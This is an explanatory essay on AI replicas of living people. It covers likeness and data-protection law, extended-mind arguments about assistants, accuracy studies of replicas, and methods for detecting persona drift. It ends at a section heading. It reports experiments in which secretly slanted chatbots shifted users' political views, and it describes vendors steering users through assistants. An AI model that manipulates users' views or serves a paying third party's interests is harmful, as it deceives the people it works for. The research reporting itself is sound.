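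In European law, the same record can be personal data about two people. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and accepted that they are also information about the examiner. Similarly, an email about a client is about both the client and the adviser who wrote it. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so a woman who makes a replica of herself for her own use probably needs nobody's permission. She loses that exemption if she opens the replica to the public.

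Asking everyone who wrote to the adviser for permission would be impractical, but the makers can replace names and cut passages that are mainly about someone else. During fine-tuning, they can include other people's messages as context but train the model to produce only her replies. This makes the model less likely to imitate her correspondents, though her replies may still quote them. The makers can also block questions about private individuals and give those people a way to complain. They should leave out her clients' files, because she never had the right to pass them on.

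### What the law protects

Most of the new laws on copying living people cover how they look and sound. In the United States, the NO FAKES bill would give people a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. It would also require online platforms to remove deepfake images that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

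A British bill goes much further. Chi Onwurah MP (2026), who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, wants to stop "stealth-twinning", in which platforms model people from their friends, purchases and viewing habits, then use the models to influence them. Her *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* provisionally defines a digital twin as a representation that simulates a person's appearance or "cognitive performance", with characteristics such as personality, values or preferences. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November (UK Parliament, *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill*, 2026). In *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, Howse (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass without government support.

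| Law | Status | Main rule for living people | Does it cover values or judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | In force since 2018 | A company needs consent or another legal ground to use personal data | Yes, as data about a person |
| California: AB 2602 | In force since January 2025 | Some vague contract terms that let a replica replace a person's work are unenforceable | No, only voice and visual likeness |
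| Tennessee: ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | People own the rights to their name, photograph, voice and likeness | No |
| US: NO FAKES bill | Blocked on the Senate floor in September 2026 | People could act against unauthorised replicas of their voice and likeness | No |
| Denmark: likeness law | Government proposal of 2025; Onwurah lists it as law in September 2026 | Sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's face, voice or body requires consent | No |
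| China: deep-synthesis and digital-human rules | Deep-synthesis rules in force since January 2023; draft digital-human rules published in April 2026 | Services that edit faces or voices must prompt users to get the person's separate consent | Mainly through the general data law |
| UK: digital twins bill | Introduced in September 2026 | Making a digital twin would require explicit consent | Yes |

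Under California's law, a contract term is unenforceable only if it lets a replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and no lawyer or union represented the person in the way the law requires. A performer whose lawyer negotiated a vague clause may therefore be bound by it.

The laws also differ on whether people can give these rights away permanently. Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, as Onwurah notes, the rights can be freely transferred and pass to heirs at death, so a nineteen-year-old singer who needs money could permanently sell the rights to her voice. The version of the NO FAKES bill that senators introduced in 2025 did not allow a living person to sell the right outright, and it limited licences to ten years. The GDPR gives people stronger protection, since nobody can sign away the right to withdraw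 consent. Treating likeness as property makes it easier both to earn money from a replica and to lose control of it.

Laws on face and voice would not help the investment adviser, because her old firm's replica only writes text. Copyright would not help either, because the firm owns her memos and copyright protects particular words, not a way of reasoning. American courts have sometimes protected more than a person's face and voice. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over an advertisement in which a robot in a blonde wig and a gown stood beside a game board like the one on her show. The advertisement did not show her face, but viewers could easily tell it meant her. Few investment advisers have a manner that the public would recognise, and the firm is using her judgment without advertising it.

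Data protection law would give her a better case if she lived in Europe. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, and its definition of profiling mentions preferences, interests, reliability and behaviour. A replica that can answer as she would about religion or politics contains data about her beliefs. A company generally needs her explicit consent to use such data, unless she has clearly made those beliefs public or another exception applies. It can use most other data without her consent if it has a legitimate interest that her rights do not override. She could object, and the company would then have to show compelling grounds for continuing.

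The British bill would remove much of that uncertainty by requiring explicit consent for every digital twin, with exemptions for purposes such as educational research. Children under 13 could not consent. But the bill's definition may be too broad, since Chi Onwurah MP expects it to cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. A film service that records a viewer's liking for westerns has such a model. If every such service had to ask for explicit consent, people would probably click through the requests without reading them, as they do with cookie notices. A narrower rule could require explicit consent only for systems that answer or act as a particular person. It would cover the adviser's replica but miss the hidden profiles that Onwurah is most worried about.

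## The view that an AI tool can be part of the person

On this view, an AI tool, such as an assistant that keeps someone's notes and drafts her replies, can become part of her mind, like her memory. Anyone who deliberately broke the tool would injure her, and a company that changed it would also be changing her.

The idea is older than AI assistants. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was available in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because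 the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

They then imagine Twin Otto, whose body and brain exactly match Otto's but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He therefore walks to 51st Street. Only the notebooks differ, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that part of the belief is in the notebook. The argument relies on functionalism, the theory that a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

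### Whether an AI assistant qualifies

People look things up all day without making every website part of their minds. Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's notebook different:

- He always has it, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

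They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

ChatGPT, which has had a long-term memory since 2024, is a good test of this view. It is on its users' phones, and asking it a question is often quicker than searching a notebook. But OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns that it does not keep every detail of past chats. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites the company's own tests, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Gaps in memory alone do not disqualify ChatGPT from being part of the person, because Inga forgets things too.

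Trust is a bigger problem. Otto does not check his notebook, but sensible people check a language model's answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that someone who uses a model well is consulting it, so it is not part of her mind. Trust also varies by task. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), which examines long-term use of language models, describes users who trust a model with coding, brainstorming or personal advice but not with citations or basic calculations. An assistant could therefore be part of someone's mind for only some purposes. Clark and Chalmers allow this, and suggest that a regular waiter might hold a diner's beliefs about her favourite meals. It is still awkward that an assistant counts less as part of a person when she checks it more carefully.

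Whether the user accepted the information earlier depends on how it got into the memory, since she cannot have accepted an entry she has never seen. If she tells ChatGPT to remember that she is travelling to Singapore in July, she is doing what Otto does when he writes something down. But since April 2025 ChatGPT has also selected memories from old conversations in the background, a process OpenAI calls "dreaming". Thurrott reports that the 2026 version updates these memories automatically and gives each user a summary she can edit. According to the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits that users cannot see all of it.

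One could drop the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* notes that it fits poorly with functionalism, since a state that works as a belief should count as one however it arose. Without the requirement, though, Otto would believe whatever a prankster wrote in his notebook, as long as Otto trusted the entry.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Clark argued in 2025, with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes, that the thesis closely fits the way people build and use models that retrieve stored information before answering. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extender", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 for a tool that adds to someone's thinking even if she doesn't automatically trust it. Unlike a notebook, an extender adapts to its user. She may lose the ability it replaces or come to depend on it, and someone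 else may manipulate her through it.

### Whether relying on a tool makes it part of the mind

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy". They say he shows that a person and a tool interact closely, then concludes that the tool is part of the person's thinking. Their paper opens with a joke that applies this reasoning to a pencil, which thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it. Nerves also interact closely with the muscles they control, but they are not part of those muscles.

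The usual reply is that Clark and Chalmers also claim that the notebook entry functions as a belief, so their argument does not rest on close interaction alone. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, blames much of the dispute on "mutual failures of communication", though he accepts that some of the disagreement is real.

Much of the debate over the extended mind thesis concerns what makes a process mental. Adams and Aizawa hold that mental states must have meaning of their own. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers have agreed on what they mean, whereas his thought about the museum needs no such agreement. Defenders of the thesis can answer that the relevant process is Otto reading and understanding the entry, which involves plenty of meaning of this kind. They add that not every step inside a brain has such meaning either.

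Adams and Aizawa also rely on evidence that brains and electronic devices process information differently. They thought this explained why brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while the devices of the time could not. Machines now do all three, so those examples no longer support the argument, although machines may still do them differently from brains.

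A more modest position is that Otto's thinking is "embedded", meaning it happens in his head but depends on the notebook. This explains his behaviour just as well and avoids the odd claim that a belief can exist outside his head.

### An assistant whose maker has its own aims

Unlike a notebook, an AI assistant can change overnight because the company that runs it can alter it, and that company may want to keep subscribers, cut costs or sell advertising.

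Clark and Chalmers allow that other people, such as a spouse, secretary or accountant, can hold someone's beliefs. These people have their own aims, so having separate aims is not enough to exclude an AI tool from being part of a person. Sudden change is not enough either, since a stroke or a surgeon can change a brain overnight. But a secretary owes her employer loyalty, which the company running an AI tool may not owe its users. The company may also profit from changing the tool, whereas nobody profits from a stroke.

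In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher suggest a test that handles this better. They reject the charge of fallacy, but argue that thinking spreads across a person and a tool only if the two together take responsibility for the meaning of what they produce. A woman who corrects her assistant's draft and stands by the result might meet this condition, and the assistant would then be part of her mind. If the assistant recommends a hotel because the hotel paid its maker, she cannot answer for the recommendation, since she does not know the reason for it. The assistant would then be serving its maker's interests rather than acting as part of her mind.

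### Injury through a tool

Carter and Palermos argue in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* that assault includes intentionally harming whatever part of a person is responsible for her mental faculties, so if a tool can be such a part, intentionally damaging it can be assault.

They count a tool as part of a person only if the two continuously affect each other during a task. A shopping list doesn't qualify because the information flows one way, but a laptop used to work through a problem can. In their example, a hacker's malware wrecks two laptops, one brand new and the other carefully arranged by its owner over two years, and they argue that only the second owner has suffered an assault.

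Carter and Palermos also discuss Neil Harbisson, an artist born unable to see colours, who wears a device fixed to his skull that turns them into sounds. In 2012 police officers tried to pull it off because they thought he was filming them at a demonstration. Carter and Palermos ask how we would describe the harm if the officers had damaged the device and scrambled the colours he hears. They think it would be prejudice in favour of biology to call this mere damage to property.

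One objection is that people can replace a laptop and restore its files within hours. Carter and Palermos reply that destroying someone's bionic leg would still be a bodily injury even if she could easily get another. They concede that backups make damage to today's hardware less serious, but say that the same problem then arises with attacks on online accounts. An AI assistant's memory is usually stored in such an account, so locking a user out could harm her more than smashing her phone.

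They knew of no court that had accepted extended assault, and claimed only that the idea deserves serious consideration. Courts could protect people like Otto without accepting it. Stealing a blind man's cane is worse than stealing an umbrella, whether or not the cane is part of him, and a judge can consider that when sentencing the thief.

### When the vendor changes the tool

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an AI agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from its principal. A vendor may be the owner while a customer is the principal. If the agent is also part of the customer's mind, the vendor can shut down part of her mind.

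The Twin Otto example suggests how a software update might change a person's beliefs. Suppose an assistant has recorded that a woman distrusts her brother's business advice, and a new version deletes the entry or replaces it with a milder one. If an entry counts as her belief only once she has accepted it, the vendor has removed one of her beliefs. If her acceptance isn't required, a milder entry may also have given her a new belief. An update can have a similar effect without changing the entry, because a new model may give the same note less weight.

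OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, according to Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*. Many protested that they had lost something important. Bye and Kuhlmann object that critics treated these complaints as symptoms of unhealthy dependence instead of listening to them as testimony about the loss. But people can mourn something that was never part of their minds. The extended-mind thesis applies more plausibly to someone who used GPT-4o every day to remember and decide things than to someone who enjoyed its company.

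If the thesis is right, accepting terms of service that let a vendor change anything is like agreeing in advance to any operation a surgeon may think of. Users would be entitled to a warning, a plain account of what will change, time on the old version, and a way to take the memories stored in the tool elsewhere. A vendor could still fix a dangerous security flaw at once, as a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency. A duty to run an old model forever would be harder to justify. A company may injure users if it secretly alters a tool's stored memories, but it does not obviously injure anyone by withdrawing the tool with fair notice.

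The user's own control also has limits. OpenAI says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

### Searches and mental privacy

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might think phones were "an important feature of human anatomy". Carter and Palermos see this as a step towards their view, though the court did not say that a phone is part of its owner.

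The requirement to get a warrant protects written records much less than the law protects a mind. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government cannot force a suspect to testify against herself, but the amendment generally does not protect what she wrote earlier voluntarily. Detectives with a warrant could therefore read Otto's notebook, while Inga could refuse to tell them what she remembers.

Palermos argues in *Cyborg Rights* (2025) that such access should worry us more than brain scanning. Scanners recover only the rough content of thoughts and need the subject's cooperation, whereas a stranger can get detailed memories from a phone. Capriati replies in *Review of Cyborg Rights* (2026) that reading someone's files still seems less serious than reading her mind. He suggests that people value their thoughts partly because words never capture them completely, while anything on a phone is already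 in words, pictures or sounds. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it is less reassuring for someone who tells her assistant things she has never told anyone else.

The law has so far given special protection to data from the nervous system. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-sensing headsets, to delete data it had recorded from a former senator, Guido Girardi. California added "neural data" to its privacy law in 2024, but excluded information inferred from other kinds of data. The definition therefore doesn't cover inferences an AI assistant makes about a user's thoughts from her messages.

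### Influence on what the person wants

An AI tool that acts as an extension of a person could follow all her instructions and still change what she wants. This differs from the usual worry about alignment, which is that an AI system will disobey the person it acts for. Suppose an assistant notes that a woman prefers quiet holidays and suggests only those. She picks one, and the assistant records her choice as further evidence of that preference. After five years she may sincerely say that she dislikes cities, and asking whether the assistant does what she wants would reveal no problem.

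In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends and what a tool adds. If a writer accepts a sentence that an AI assistant suggests, it may be hard to say whether she had meant to write it.

Experiments show that such influence is possible. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) asked 2,582 people to write about political and social questions and gave some of them an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, those who had used the tool expressed views closer to the side it favoured. Most had not noticed the bias, and warning people about it did not reduce the effect.

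In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divide a city's budget with a chatbot's help. The researchers had secretly given some chatbots a liberal or conservative slant. Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when that side opposed their own party. People who knew more about AI seemed somewhat less affected.

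In both experiments, the researchers added the bias deliberately and measured its effects after brief use. Neither shows how an ordinary assistant changes someone over ten years. The assistant would have far more opportunities to influence its user in that time, but the user would also have more time to notice its biases.

Friends and books also change what people want, so influence is not always bad. It is more troubling when the person would object if she knew how it happened, for example because an advertiser paid for it. Vendors could disclose such payments and show users which memories led to a suggestion. A user could also write down what she wants before asking the assistant, and make some decisions without it. Otto has no other memory to compare with his notebook, so he could not do this reliably and would need someone he trusts to check it.

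## How closely today's replicas match the people they copy

Nobody has emulated a human, so the evidence on how accurate copies are comes from replicas, and the two largest tests seem to disagree. In one, replicas gave the same survey answers as the people they copied almost three-quarters of the time, only a little less often than people repeated their own answers. In the other, a replica that had a person's answers to more than 500 questions was hardly more accurate than one that had only facts such as age, income and politics. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured and which questions it asked.

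### Replicas compared with people's own second answers

Park and colleagues tested their replicas of 1,052 Americans on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' backgrounds and opinions. A replica's answer counted as correct only if it matched the person's exactly. The researchers left out 27 questions that were nearly the same as ones in the interview. Two weeks later, participants retook the surveys and replayed the money games.

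| What the replica had to work with | Survey answers matched | Correlation on five personality traits | Average error in money games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Both, using a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
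| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Random guessing would match 35% of the survey answers, and always choosing the most common answer would match 59.3%. A replica that knew only someone's demographics did little better than that second figure. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between 59.3% and the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again.

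Test-retest agreement, the 79.5% in the last row, is a fairer standard than 100% because people misread questions, waver between two options or don't much care. The 2024 version of the study reported 85%, which was the replicas' accuracy divided by this agreement rather than the share of answers they got right. That ratio is now 92% for replicas with both interview and survey answers, and about 95% for the fine-tuned model. These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because always giving the most common answer would score about 75%.

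A replica can also score higher than a person's test-retest agreement. Someone who says "agree" nine times out of ten will repeat her own answer only 82% of the time, but a replica that always said "agree" would match her 90% of the time. A replica could therefore equal the benchmark and still lack a lot of information about her. Replicas also give much more consistent answers than people do. When Park and colleagues ran 200 of them twice, the replicas with both kinds of material gave the same survey answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the people themselves.

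Some of the accuracy comes from finding answers in the transcript. Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 interviews and judged that participants had stated the answer to about 10% of the survey questions and implied it for another 31%. One participant, for example, had been on disability benefits for 17 years and so probably had no supervisor at work. But when the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This matters for consent because a person who held back most of her story would be almost as easy to copy, at least by this measure.

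Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data. Academic researchers can apply for the participants' survey answers, but the team has not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot rebuild the replicas that rely on them.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested replicas on mostly new material. Their participants had already spent over two hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The team, based mainly at Columbia University, then invited them to 19 further studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing false news. It had registered 164 outcomes in advance. Replicas running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as the people they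 copied.

This team gave partial credit. If a person answered 5 on a seven-point scale and the replica answered 6, the replica scored 0.833. On average, replicas with all the personal data scored 0.748. Replicas with only demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could be due to chance. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 0.748 can't be compared directly with Park and colleagues' 72.8%, because random guessing scores 0.629 on this team's measure and 35% on theirs.

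Peng and colleagues also measured how well the replicas reflected differences between people. For each outcome, they correlated the replicas' answers with the people's answers. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in who scored higher, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average was 0.20, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Demographics alone gave 0.145, so the extra data helped here, though not much.

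### Close on every answer, but the same for everyone

A replica can come close to someone's answers without capturing what is distinctive about them. In an invented example, three people rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their three replicas give the same answers as one another.

| Statement | Ada | Ben | Cara | All three replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises matters | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
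| I worry about money | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Taxes should go up | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheating is fine if nobody gets hurt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

No replica's answer is more than one point off, and the replicas' average score with partial credit is 0.89. The correlations between each person's four answers and their replica's are also high, at 0.98 for Ada, 0.89 for Ben and 0.85 for Cara. But most people value promises and disapprove of cheating, so a replica can get this pattern right without knowing anything about Ada.

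But a campaigner couldn't use the replicas to find out which of the three people most favours higher taxes, because the replicas all answer 4. To find out whether replicas capture differences between people, researchers have to take one question at a time and correlate the replicas' answers with the real answers across people, as Peng and colleagues did.

Replicas can also rank people correctly while getting every answer wrong. If they had answered 7, 5 and 6 on taxes, each answer would have been two points too high, and their score on that question would have dropped from 0.89 to 0.67. But they would have put Ada, Cara and Ben in the right order, with a perfect correlation across people.

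Park and colleagues calculate their main personality correlations within each person, across traits. They also report correlations across people, which are lower. For replicas built from interviews, the personality correlation is 0.83 within a person but 0.56 across people. For the money games, the figures are 0.48 and 0.11. The fine-tuned model got the lowest error of any replica in the games by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

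### Why the two tests still differ

The choice of measure does not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues estimate a correlation across people of 0.64 for replicas given both interview and survey answers, compared with an average of 0.20 in the Columbia study.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining gap. The General Social Survey asks about religion, family, work and politics, which the interviews also covered and on which many people have settled views. Few people have a settled view of an unfamiliar hiring algorithm, and their personality test results are little help in predicting what they would think of it. Peng and colleagues checked this by training a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even when it was trained on 650 people's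 answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers seem to contain only limited information about these outcomes, whichever model is used.

Newer models make better use of the data they are given. With the same interviews and survey answers, Park and colleagues' replicas matched 68.3% of survey answers when run on GPT-4o and 72.8% when run on Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model did not bring a similar gain in the money games. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and Claude found some basis for a guess in only about 5% of cases.

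### Five ways replicas distort people

Peng and colleagues identify five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: replicas are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: replicas with all the personal data answered more like replicas built from demographics alone than like the people they copied.
- Representation bias: replicas were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
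- Ideological bias: replicas were more trusting of other people than their originals were, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: replicas knew too many facts and reasoned too well.

Park and colleagues looked for similar distortions in their own replicas and found that several were much weaker when the replicas were built from rich material. Replicas built from demographics agreed with a generic replica 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. Replicas built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic replica 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The accuracy gap between education groups also shrank, from 6.9 points to 2.7. But replicas were still too rational in the money games, however much information they were given about the person.

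Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same problem in six other models, using the Columbia participants' data. In one classic experiment, people see a high or low number before guessing how many countries there are in Africa, and their guesses shift towards that number. Most of the replicas gave the correct answer, 54. In another, people decide whether to accept a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but between 0.2% and 9.4% of replicas did in the five models with reported figures. A replica that accepts a vaccine the person would refuse is not representing her, even if she might be better off following its advice.

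Overall accuracy in these experiments was between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. Zhang and Ma also compared free writing. In English, richer personal data made the replicas' texts more like those of the people they copied in theme, but not in style. The human writers still named specific people and places more often than their replicas did.

### Whether replicas can stand in for missing people

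Researchers would like to use replicas to save money on human participants. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) worked out how accurate replicas would have to be for this, and reanalysed 12 experiments in which each participant saw one of two versions of a question. A replica can reproduce the average difference between the versions even if it can't predict which people will answer higher or lower than others who saw the same version.

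In an experiment on framing, where describing the same choice as a gain or a loss changes what people choose, the average effect was similar in people (0.76 standard deviations) and their replicas (0.94). But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between person and replica was 0.003, which means the replicas' answers had almost no relation to those of the individuals they copied. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

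If this correlation is *r*, replicas can reduce the statistical uncertainty of a result (its variance) by at most *r*². To make up for recruiting only 90% of the people a study needed, *r*² must be more than 0.1, so *r* must be more than about 0.32. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26. Wang and colleagues hid 10% of the human answers and tried to make up the loss with replicas 500 times per experiment, and never succeeded.

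These replicas ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, so Wang and colleagues also tested newer models on questions where knowing a person's party should help a great deal. The replicas predicted how warmly American partisans felt about each party and how they thought the other side felt. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.22. Longer descriptions of each person helped some models and made others worse.

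For a copy of one person, these correlations matter more than the averages, because the copy has to be right where that person differs from similar people.

### What the tests leave out

In all of these studies, the replica's information about a person came from questionnaires or from one interview with a stranger. None of the studies compared the replica's predictions with those of a spouse or an old friend, so they cannot show whether a replica predicts a person's answers better than the people close to them can. Medical researchers have tested relatives' predictions, but on different questions.

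They also provide little evidence about rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to leave a marriage or report an employer. In Park and colleagues' games, the largest possible bonus was $10. Their interviewer asked people about a crossroads in their lives, but the researchers did not test whether a replica could have predicted what someone chose. That would be hard to test because a person makes such a choice only once and usually describes it afterwards, knowing how it turned out.

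The replicas answered questions but did not act. A replica that negotiates for someone has to notice when something is wrong, resist pressure, and know when to stop and ask. Small mismatches also add up. If a task involves ten independent choices and a replica matches each with 72.8% probability, it will match all ten about 4% of the time. The person herself, repeating each choice with 79.5% probability, would repeat all ten only about 10% of the time, so many of these mismatches would be harmless, but an accuracy score does not show which ones would be serious.

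### How accurate a replica needs to be

The right standard depends on what people want the replica for:

- For trying out survey questions or rehearsing a difficult conversation, plausible answers are enough, because mistakes cost little. Today's replicas meet this standard.
- For estimating what a population thinks, the averages must be right even if individual answers are not. In the Columbia studies, the averages were off by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error from asking ten random people. Anyone using replicas for this still needs a human sample to check them against.
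- For drafting messages that the person reads before sending, matching her three times out of four may be good enough, provided that she really does correct the fourth.
- For picking out individuals, such as which employees would accept a transfer, replicas need a high correlation across people on that particular question. A correlation of 0.2 is far too low for a decision that affects someone's job.
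- For spending money or making agreements unsupervised, serious errors must be rare, and the replica must recognise unfamiliar cases and refer them to the person. None of these studies measured either.
- For helping to decide on treatment for a patient who cannot object, a replica should beat both her relatives and a guess at what most people want, including for patients whose wishes are unusual.

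## How a copy's drift from the original can be detected

A replica that is accurate enough for its job today may not be next year. Drift is change over time that takes a copy away from the original or from its own starting point, and the word covers four different problems:

- A replica slips out of role during a long conversation. It begins as a blunt retired judge and an hour later sounds like any helpful chatbot.
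- A copy rewrites its own stated values, because its makers let it edit the file that describes it.
- The underlying model changes. The file about the person stays the same, but a different AI model now reads it.
- The original changes and the copy does not. A woman leaves her church, and her replica goes on defending its teachings.

In the last case the copy has not changed, so testing the copy alone cannot reveal the problem. Most research concerns the other three cases. Most of that research uses invented characters, so its methods can be applied to copies of real people more safely than its numerical results can.

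### Asking the same questions again

The simplest test is to question a copy on its first day, keep the answers, and ask the same questions later. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, turned this into a number. They asked AI characters about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation started and again at intervals during it. An embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then compared each later answer with the first:

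drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the answer at turn *t*, and E turns each answer into a list of numbers. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If a replica's first and latest answers about money have a cosine of 0.92, its drift is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

Luo and Laban suspected that characters drifted partly because they confused their own earlier lines with their partner's. Labelling each past line as "self" or "partner" reduced drift on most of the questions. It also stopped "echoing", in which one character takes over the other's role. Without the labels, human checkers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which models were talking. Echoing is a risk for a replica that negotiates with other people's AI agents. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and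 Geiping, 2026) reports that in 20-turn debates some models shifted their partners towards their own style, while others, such as GPT-4.1 nano, easily took on their partner's style.

The formula can miss important changes. "I would always lend my brother money" and "I would never lend my brother money" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close. A replica that misrepresents someone on the first day and keeps doing so in the same words gets a perfect score of zero.

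Answers to direct questions can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played people with different degrees of ADHD in 18-turn conversations. The models filled in a symptom questionnaire in character, and other AI models rated how the characters came across. Between turns 6 and 18, the models playing characters with the strongest symptoms still described those symptoms correctly but showed them less: their self-ratings rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5.

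### Slipping out of role

Kenneth Li and co-authors reported in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected that the instructions lost influence as the conversation grew. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer models in long coding sessions and found that 17 shifted considerably away from the usual assistant manner. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, as many systems do when it gets too long, did not reliably undo the shift.

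In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preventing persona drift in 1,200 conversations. Four models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, AI judges scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54.

| What the model received during the conversation | Average score at the start | Average score at the end | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
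|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The whole character description again | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the particular behaviours that had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

None of these methods stopped the drift. Repeating the reminder or the description only when the judges detected drift worked no better overall than repeating it on a fixed schedule. The tailored instructions did best, but they aimed to return the student to how it behaved in the first four turns. The same method would keep a replica behaving as it did in its first few minutes, whether or not that behaviour resembled the person's.

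Sometimes a fault in the surrounding software causes the drift. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a personal AI agent named Paul that suddenly began referring to Paul as somebody else. The software sent the model Paul's description when a session began but not when the session resumed. In a reconstruction, 37 of 40 sessions with this fault went wrong after routine automated checks, compared with none of 20 in which the model got the description every turn.

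Some of the faulty agents went back to chatting normally once the user objected. Fraile Navarro then asked such agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered as Paul; the rest said they were Claude, the underlying model. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. A family chatting with a replica could easily miss a failure like this, so the replica's operator should log exactly what the model receives and replies at each turn.

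### Repeating a survey of values

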